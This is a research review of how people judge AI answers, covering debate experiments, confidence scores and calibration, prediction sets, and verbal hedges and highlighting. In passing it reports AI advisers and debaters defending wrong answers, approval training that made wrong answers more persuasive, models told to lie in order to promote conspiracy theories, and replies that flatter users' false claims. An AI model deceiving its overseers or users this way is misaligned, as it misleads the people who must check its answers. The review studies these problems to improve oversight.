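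The first experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote an argument for the right answer to a question about it and another for a wrong answer. These arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text. The team then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

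Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Two debaters read a science fiction story that the judge could not see, then argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for a randomly assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

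With human debaters, most of them experienced, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser. With GPT-4 in these roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is not a detectable difference. GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotes and at defending wrong answers. As a single adviser arguing for a wrong answer, it misled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers.

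The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, the adviser hid key evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. A debate opponent can supply that evidence. In 46% of the mistakes judges made after human debates, the debater with the right answer overlooked evidence or used it badly, which a more skilled debater might avoid.

A few months later, another experiment found that AI debaters did help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo with the same kind of stories. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy. Judges could also tell to some extent when they were right. After reading a debate, they were at least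 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they got 94% of those right.

### Why the hidden story matters

Only the debaters can read the story, which makes them experts relative to the judge. The story also gives both sides a fixed body of evidence. Software marks a quote as verified if the words appear in the story, so a debater can choose misleading passages but can't pass off invented ones as verified.

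In an invented example, a judge must decide whether a pilot in a story knew that the ship was damaged. One debater quotes the pilot telling the crew that the engines are fine. The other quotes a later line in which the pilot admits lying. The judge can then reject the first argument without reading the story. With a single adviser, the judge might never have learned of the later line.

Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give verified evidence. Otherwise, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right. The method might also work for disputes about a contract or a medical record, where both sides can quote the same document. Running a computer program can sometimes settle a claim about it. But an AI's advantage may lie in long chains of reasoning or in knowledge that no single document contains. A verified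 quote also doesn't show that an inference from it is sound.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that, when debaters have no hidden information, judges who read a debate don't consistently do better than judges who answer directly.

### Debates about the real world

Two later experiments replaced the stories with real questions on which people already had beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, which it cited. Carro and colleagues used ten little-known topics in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing from its own knowledge. Both teams recorded people's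 judgments before and after the arguments:

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate helped mostly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right judgment to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of sessions with a debate.

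This comparison favours debate, because the single adviser was wrong about half the time by design. The published figures show that people were right in 84% of sessions where the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% where it didn't. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would make more correct judgments than they did with the debates, though they would still miss most of the adviser's errors. Michael and colleagues describe the single adviser as a worst case, and it is a fair test for an AI that may be trying to deceive. The experiments don't show that debate would improve decisions overall for an ordinary chatbot that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of this situation and concludes that it is hard to help people who know that an AI is right most of the time.

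The gain in the science experiment is also less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, because the researchers had deliberately included many people who held false beliefs about the topic. If a debate only made such people unsure, their accuracy would rise towards 50%. The group had about 90 members, judging by its percentages, and with so few people a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The group with a single adviser started at 51.3%, so becoming unsure would not have raised its score.

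Carro and colleagues got better results by combining the judgments of people who had read the same kind of debate and giving more weight to confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Does persuasion favour the truth?

Debate can work only if skill at arguing helps the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. Khan and colleagues tested this by having models write several versions of each argument and keep the one that another model found most persuasive. An AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. But the judge became less accurate when advisers arguing alone became more persuasive.

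Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a language model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. Both findings suggest that it is risky to rely on a judge who hears only one side, but neither refutes the case for debate, since an AI opponent would have the same skills.

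In one-to-one conversation, true claims are not guaranteed to persuade people more than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which was told to argue for or against the theory and allowed to lie. Models could either raise or lower belief in the theory, and people trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted it than after one that argued against it. However, large changes in belief were more common after arguments against the theory, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. This suggests that hearing the other side helps even after someone has been misled, at least when the correction is true.

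It is less clear whether debate will keep working as the gap between judge and debaters grows. In the experiments with stories, that gap was a few thousand words of text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight methods in four games. For a given difference in ability, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

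## How much does a confidence score help, and how much could it?

A debate takes minutes to read, while a confidence score is a single number. A good score would let people accept most answers quickly and save their effort for the doubtful ones. How well this works depends on how accurate the score is and on whether people know anything the AI doesn't.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier, which chooses between fixed options, gives each option a probability. If it gives "sparrow" 80% and "finch" 20%, the display shows "sparrow, 80%". The calculation doesn't guarantee that answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time, and with large neural networks they often aren't.

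Developers can get a confidence score from a language model in three ways. The first is to use the probability the model calculates for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. This works less well for free text, where the probability is divided among many wordings of the same answer.

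Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many replies have the same meaning. If eight out of ten agree, the score is 80%. Asking ten times takes ten times as much computing as asking once, and a wrong answer will get a high score if the model repeats it every time.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how confident it is. Anyone can do this, even with a chatbot whose token probabilities are hidden.

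### How researchers check calibration

Researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 43 (86%) | 9 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

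0.20 × 5 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.50 × 9 = 8.5 points, or 0.085

Scores can be well calibrated without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. If an AI is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a score of 75%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but identical for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one. Developers can often repair poor calibration by lowering all the scores with a formula fitted to questions with known answers. This leaves the order of the scores almost unchanged, so it does little to improve the AUROC.

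Recent models can still be badly calibrated. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks it out of 24 similar ones. The AI's token probabilities averaged 97%, but it picked the right piece only 53% of the time, for a calibration error of 0.44. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the right one reduced the error to 0.15, with an AUROC of 0.65. In tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, adding pieces that were easy to confuse raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' reported uncertainty.

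Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did on multiple-choice questions. Across four models that answered without a reasoning trace, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The best source of a confidence score therefore seems to depend on the task.

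Kumaran also tested whether a model's stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for confidence stated as a number and 0.13 for verbal labels, but only 0.02 for token probabilities. If stated confidence were mainly an estimate of correctness, it should have predicted both about equally well. The pattern for stated confidence also held in models with reasoning traces.

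One possible explanation is that the models withheld answers whose confidence fell below some cut-off. To check this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. A user who reads "90% confident" may therefore be learning more about whether the model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right. The models tested were smaller or older than the leading models at the end of 2026, and the leading models may behave differently.

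### Scores that changed reliance but not accuracy

Even a well-calibrated score may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Some saw a well-calibrated score, given as the number of times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five levels of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. The AI was right on 75% of these cases and people on 65%.

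Participants who saw the confidence scores chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. Those who didn't see scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the final decisions of participants who saw scores were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't.

Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, people had usually reached the same answer already, so the score could correct few mistakes. When its confidence was low, people were also unsure, and their own answers were no better than the AI's. Some participants had the person's marital status, which the AI lacked, but this made no detectable difference. With only nine people in each of its eight groups, the experiment could have missed a modest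 gain.

Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence changed what people believed about its answers. But whether people accepted those answers depended more on how accurate they had seen the AI be.

In their own experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges from the puzzle game and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. With only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and couldn't tell the right choices from the wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of each piece, along with a warning on the choices they knew were wrong. People now accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But no real system can identify all its wrong answers like this. When the researchers instead placed the warnings using the model's own uncertainty, the warnings didn't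 improve people's judgments, because that uncertainty was barely better than chance at picking out errors (an AUROC of about 0.55).

### When a score can change the best decision

A score can improve a decision only if it changes which answer the person should choose. Suppose a task has two options. The AI is 70% confident in its answer, and the user has independent evidence that counts three to one against it. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying odds:

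(70 ÷ 30) × (1 ÷ 3) = 0.78, which is a probability of 44%

The AI's answer is now more likely to be wrong than right, so the user should override it. A user who knew only that the AI is right 85% of the time on average would calculate:

(85 ÷ 15) × (1 ÷ 3) = 1.89, which is a probability of 65%

This user would accept the answer in such cases and be wrong more often than right. The score helps by showing that this answer is less likely to be right than most.

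The evidence a user needs for overriding the AI rises steeply with its confidence:

| AI's confidence | Evidence needed against its answer |
|---|---|
| 55% | more than 1.2 to 1 |
| 70% | more than 2.3 to 1 |
| 85% | more than 5.7 to 1 |
| 95% | more than 19 to 1 |

If the user's own evidence never counts against the AI's answer by more than two to one, an answer with 70% confidence is still at least 54% likely to be right, so the user should accept it with or without the score. On a two-option task, an AI's confidence in its preferred answer can't fall below 50%, so a user with no evidence of their own should always accept that answer.

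Confidence scores can add little even when the user knows something useful. Suppose the AI is certain of half its answers, always correctly, and accurately reports 70% confidence in the other half, so that it is right 85% of the time overall. The user's own evidence always favors the right answer with three-to-one odds, so the user alone is right 75% of the time. Without scores, the user does best by accepting every AI answer, which gives 85% accuracy. With scores, the user does best by relying on their own judgment whenever the AI is unsure. This raises accuracy on those answers from 70% to 75% and overall accuracy to 87.5%, a gain of only 2.5 points even with perfect scores used perfectly.

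The calculation also requires the user's evidence to be independent of the AI's. If the AI's 70% already takes the same evidence into account, counting that evidence again would lead the user to reject an answer that is probably right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly points out that higher scores on standard tests show that a model's answers are more useful on their own, but how well the model assists someone depends on how useful its answers are when combined with what that person knows.

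This explains the result of Zhang and colleagues' experiment. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so the AI was right in more than half of the disagreements. Participants would have done best on average by always taking the AI's answer, even when its score was close to 50%, unless they knew which of their own judgments were unusually reliable.

### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong answers

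The framework that Guo and colleagues published in 2024 measures how close people come to this kind of ideal reasoning. It looks at cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, and it compares people's accuracy with three reference points:

- **Baseline:** the accuracy of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- **Benchmark:** the accuracy of an ideal Bayesian decision-maker who chooses between the two answers using everything the person could see.
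- **Constrained benchmark:** the accuracy of the same ideal decision-maker, who must accept the AI's answer as often as the person did but can choose the best cases in which to do so.

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that combining the two can add. The framework expresses each loss as a share of this distance:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

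discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − person's accuracy) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose the baseline is 70%, the benchmark is 80%, the constrained benchmark is 79% and people reach 73%. The reliance loss is then 0.1 and the discrimination loss is 0.6. Persuading these people to accept more or fewer answers overall could gain them only one point, while helping them choose better which answers to accept could gain them six.

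Guo and colleagues found this pattern in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school admission test questions. People accepted the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly ever have overruled it. The benchmark was therefore barely above the baseline, and no display could have produced much complementary performance.

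The benchmark depends on an estimate. When every case is a different text, the researchers have to group similar cases, or the ideal decision-maker could memorize the answer to each one. The benchmark comes out too low if the groups are too broad and too high if they are too narrow.

### What people don't already know

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use the same ideal decision-maker in *Explanations are a Means to an End* to ask what an explanation could add. A program calculates the explanation from the case and the AI's answer, so an ideal user who can see both learns nothing new from it about the right answer. The same is true of a confidence score calculated from details the user can see. Such explanations and scores can help real people only because people don't get all the useful information out of a case by themselves.

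The researchers therefore propose estimating how much a perfect reader could gain from the details of a case, how much of that gain people already achieve, and how much an explanation changes people's actual results. They applied this to two earlier experiments. On the hotel reviews, people deciding without explanations achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain, and highlighting raised their accuracy by 10 points. On Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by at most two points in either direction. A pilot test without explanations could have shown in advance that adding them would make little difference.

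A gain in accuracy doesn't show that people used the information. Even random highlighting raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by 7 points, probably just because people followed the AI more often.

Guo and colleagues also disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to let people verify the answer. They think even a plain statement of the AI's overall accuracy can help if it leads people to use their own knowledge at the right moments.

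Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turned this idea into a way of choosing an AI. They define the value of a new piece of information as the difference between two ideal results:

added value = best result using the person's decision and the new information − best result using the person's decision alone

In one experiment, 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two details whose names the researchers had hidden from participants, including the quality of the materials, so it could add more to what people could work out themselves. It reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI.

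This difference was small, and the choice of explanation mattered more. With the AI that had more to add, showing SHAP values alone reduced errors by 5.9 points, about as much as showing no explanation. Adding highlights to the details that gave the AI its advantage over people increased the reduction to 6.9 points. With the other AI, the same highlighting reduced errors by only 5.3 points, less than the average reduction for that AI. The researchers had built the advantage into the task, so the method still needs to be tested on a task where the AI's extra knowledge arises naturally.

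In their analysis of another group's experiment on faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal decision-maker could have obtained, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only 30%, so people would have done better by copying the AI.

### Exaggerated confidence

If people make too little use of good advice, a designer could make the AI look more confident than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks, including dating paintings and recognising sarcasm. They first recorded how people reacted to advice and found that about half the time people didn't change their response at all. They then trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to search for the confidence scores that would lead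 people to the most accurate final answers. The resulting scores exaggerated the AI's confidence, by a large amount even for answers that were only slightly more likely than not to be right.

In a follow-up in Britain, new participants were more accurate with the exaggerated scores, by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on recognising cities. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, but it was much better than a typical individual. On paintings it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone, so people could have gained just by accepting more of its advice.

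Exaggerated confidence scores can also cause mistakes. In the earlier example, the user should override an answer with 70% confidence. If the display shows 85% instead, the user will calculate a 65% chance that the answer is right and accept it. Exaggeration most harms people who have good evidence of their own and combine it correctly with the score.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They also note that users may adapt. Someone who learns that answers marked 85% are right only 70% of the time will start to read 85% as 70%, and the benefit of the exaggeration will disappear. If people discover that the designer changed the numbers on purpose, they may stop believing accurate scores too.

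### Scores that fit the user's own confidence

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions. They assume that a sensible person never becomes less willing to act when either the AI's confidence or the person's own increases.

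In an invented example, a doctor should treat patients who have more than a 50% chance of benefiting. The AI gives each patient a 40% or a 60% chance, and the doctor leans for or against treatment before seeing this score. Each of the four combinations has the same number of patients, and these are their true chances of benefiting:

| | AI's score is 40% | AI's score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor leans against treatment | 55% | 30% |
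| Doctor leans towards treatment | 25% | 90% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, because each column's average equals its score. The doctor's judgment is also informative, since patients benefit more often when the doctor leans towards treatment. But a doctor who leans against treatment should treat the patients with the *lower* score. No doctor would guess this, and any sensible rule will lead to the wrong decision for some of these patients.

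Calibrating the scores separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration, solves this. The AI would then show this doctor 55%, 30%, 25% or 90%, and the doctor could treat every patient with a score above 50%. Unlike exaggerating the scores, this makes them more accurate for the person who sees them, so it works without misleading users. But the system has to ask for the user's judgment before showing a score, and its developers need records of many earlier judgments and outcomes.

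*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with 703 people in a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers controlled how well the AI's scores fitted players' confidence by biasing which cards players saw.

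Players whose first guess was the worse bet were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the better one if the AI's scores fitted their own confidence well. These groups also saw different samples of cards, which may explain part of the difference. In a fairer comparison, the cards stayed the same and an AI whose scores fitted poorly was recalibrated. This raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points, and there was only weak evidence that it helped players whose first guess had been the worse bet. The recalibration removed only part of the mismatch, so a more thorough one might help more.

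### Short lists instead of scores

An AI can show a prediction set instead of one answer and a score. A prediction set is a short list of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. A longer list means the AI is less certain.

The usual method is called conformal prediction. Suppose developers want lists that contain the right bird species 90% of the time. They run a classifier on 99 photographs of known species and note the probability it gives to the true species in each. In 90 of the 99, this probability is at least 20%. The program then lists every species to which the classifier gives 20% or more. If a new photograph gets 70% for sparrow, 25% for finch and 5% for wren, the list is "sparrow, finch". If it gets 98% for sparrow, the list is just "sparrow".

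The method works even if the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated, because the cut-off is based on how the classifier actually performed. But new photographs have to resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. The 90% is also an average over all photographs, so the lists could contain the right answer far less often for a rare species.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared these lists with no help and with a fixed list of the AI's top three answers. They gave 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects, identifying emotions in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often:

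| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top answer is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Top three contain the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Prediction set contains the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of prediction set | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks, with standardised differences of 0.4 to 0.7. On emotions, they scored 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Most of the benefit came from cases where the set had a single entry. Longer sets came up on cases that people also found hard without help, the same overlap Zhang and colleagues found.

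People with prediction sets were still less accurate than the AI's top answer alone on emotions and names. They beat the AI on objects, even though they saw each photograph for only about a fifth of a second. Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's top answer with a confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prediction set is better than a confidence score.

A designer can also require people to choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this on 2,751 people, who made more than 194,000 decisions about what photographs showed. People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who were free to ignore it. With a strict list, users only have to choose among the remaining options and don't have to judge when to trust the AI.

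A user who must choose from the list will be wrong whenever it leaves out the right answer, even if they would have got it right alone. Shorter lists make the choice easier but leave out the right answer more often. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to keep mistakes by people who would have been right alone below a limit that the designer sets, using only records of decisions people made without help. They found that a stricter limit can lower overall accuracy. A designer therefore has to decide how many of these mistakes to accept in order to prevent a larger number of others.

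## Is uncertainty better shown in words, colours or charts?

An AI system can show 60% confidence as a number, in words such as "I'm not sure, but", as red shading on a few words, or as a chart. The format can't add information to the underlying score, but it can affect whether people notice the doubt and act on it, such as by looking for another source.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested verbal hedges on 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. For some groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No".

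People without AI were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for people who saw AI answers without hedges. Accuracy was 72.8% for people who saw personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". It was 67.9% for people who saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and this was not a significant gain over answers without hedges.

The published estimates also show how many right and wrong answers people accepted, which gives a d′ for each kind of answer:

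| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| Personal group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| Personal group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. People in the personal group told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with and without a hedge, and in both cases they did better than people in the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with the AI in general. They reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers with a hedge and 23% of those without one.

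An impersonal hedge mostly made people accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong. This analysis was exploratory and covered only eight questions, so the differences in d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, are uncertain.

About 21% of people given personal hedges attributed the doubt to the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of those given impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Personal hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid such hedges.

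Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. These rates measure only how often people accept answers. An expression of doubt helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong.

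### What readers think a model knows

Readers also judge answers without hedges by their tone and length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of answers with the models' own probabilities. In the main experiments, 301 people read models' answers to exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

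With the models' ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, was much higher for the models' own probabilities:

| | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
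| GPT-4o mini, trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' calculations contained useful information about their mistakes that the text didn't convey. These models are far weaker than today's, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the gap could differ for a current chatbot.

In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies.

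The same experiments included a doubtful, a moderately sure and a confident version of each answer. To simulate a model that hedges according to its own probability of being right, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched that probability. In those ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that hedges based on a reasonably good confidence score can help people tell the difference, but nobody in the experiments used a model that hedged this way.

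On the exam questions, people also chose an answer themselves, and matching the wording to the model's probability didn't make their choices more accurate. Readers who know nothing about the subject should still choose the option the model rates most likely, because knowing that it's doubtful doesn't help them find a better one. Hedged wording would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or leave the question blank.

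### Corrections that readers miss

Models also use soft wording when a user has made a mistake, and the user may then miss the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with requests that relied on false statements, such as a student's request for search terms on something a teacher had supposedly said. About 65% of the replies from seven models questioned the false statement, but typically fewer than half of those said outright that it was wrong. The rest only hinted at a problem, for example by calling the statement an oversimplification. Some replies also praised or confirmed it.

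The researchers then asked 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese to rate the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit correction reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, only 47% of the English speakers' ratings and 44% of the German speakers' described the statement as inaccurate, compared with 29% in both languages after an indirect correction. Replies averaged about 47 lines, and the correction usually took up two or three of them.

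Chinese speakers responded differently. The only replies that significantly corrected their beliefs first affirmed the statement and then questioned it indirectly. The researchers warn that the Chinese participants were also more educated, so language may not explain the difference.

This experiment used only false statements, so it can't show whether plain corrections help people tell true statements from false ones. Such corrections might also lead people to reject true statements that a model wrongly corrects. When the researchers started the models' replies with "Wait a minute", the models objected more often, but some of the added objections were to true statements.

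### How a probability becomes a colour

A hedge usually applies to a whole answer, while colour can mark the doubtful part. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe a common method. A program records the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. If a word consists of several tokens, the program averages the logarithms of their probabilities and converts the result:

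uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

Suppose a model writes a word as three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%. The average log probability is −0.34, which converts back to 71%, so the word's uncertainty is 29%. The program then colours words whose uncertainty is above a chosen level, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

An unlikely word isn't necessarily wrong. A model describing a painkiller could say that it "eases", "relieves" or "reduces" pain. If each verb has a probability of about 30%, the program will colour whichever one the model picks, although all three are right. A popular myth may have a probability of 98%, so the program won't colour it.

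### Highlights in computer code

Programming has the same problem, because a programmer can give a new variable almost any name. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared highlights on unlikely tokens with highlights on tokens that programmers would probably need to change. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model. They had up to ten minutes per program and saw a different display each time.

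To find the likely changes, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same code. They highlighted the tokens that at least four out of six of these programmers had changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
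| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting tokens to which the model gave a low probability had no measurable benefit over showing no highlights. In one program, these highlights marked correct words such as "if" and "return" but missed the mistake, an extra zero. Highlighting tokens that were likely to be edited marked only that zero.

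People worked significantly faster with highlights on likely changes than with highlights on unlikely tokens, and they made more of their edits in the right places. This is some evidence that the highlights helped them separate faulty code from sound code, although the difference in tests passed could be due to chance. The highlights also had an unrealistic advantage because they came from people who had already corrected the same programs, while a real product would have to predict the necessary changes in new code.

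### One score, several scores or coloured words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested uncertainty displays at three levels of detail on 192 people. Each person judged GPT-4o mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions and could open links or search the web. Half the answers were wrong. One display gave the whole answer a single uncertainty score, shown as a bar. Another showed the answer as a diagram of claims and the arguments for or against them, each with its own score. The most detailed display shaded uncertain words in red.

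| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

Shading was supposed to draw attention to doubt, but it raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, perhaps because marking a few words in red made the rest look certain. The increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The small rise in d′ is also doubtful, because another set of rates in the paper gives 0.99 without shading and 0.97 with it. Shading therefore seems to have made people accept more answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

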